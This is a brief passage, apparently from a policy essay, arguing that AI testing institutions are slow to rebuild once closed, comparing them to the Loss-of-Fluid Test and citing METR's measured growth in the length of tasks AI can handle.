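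Safety institutions take much longer to build. The Loss-of-Fluid Test took fifteen years to go from proposal to first nuclear test. Suppose a government closed its AI testing body during a quiet period and needed only two years to rebuild it after progress resumed. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.
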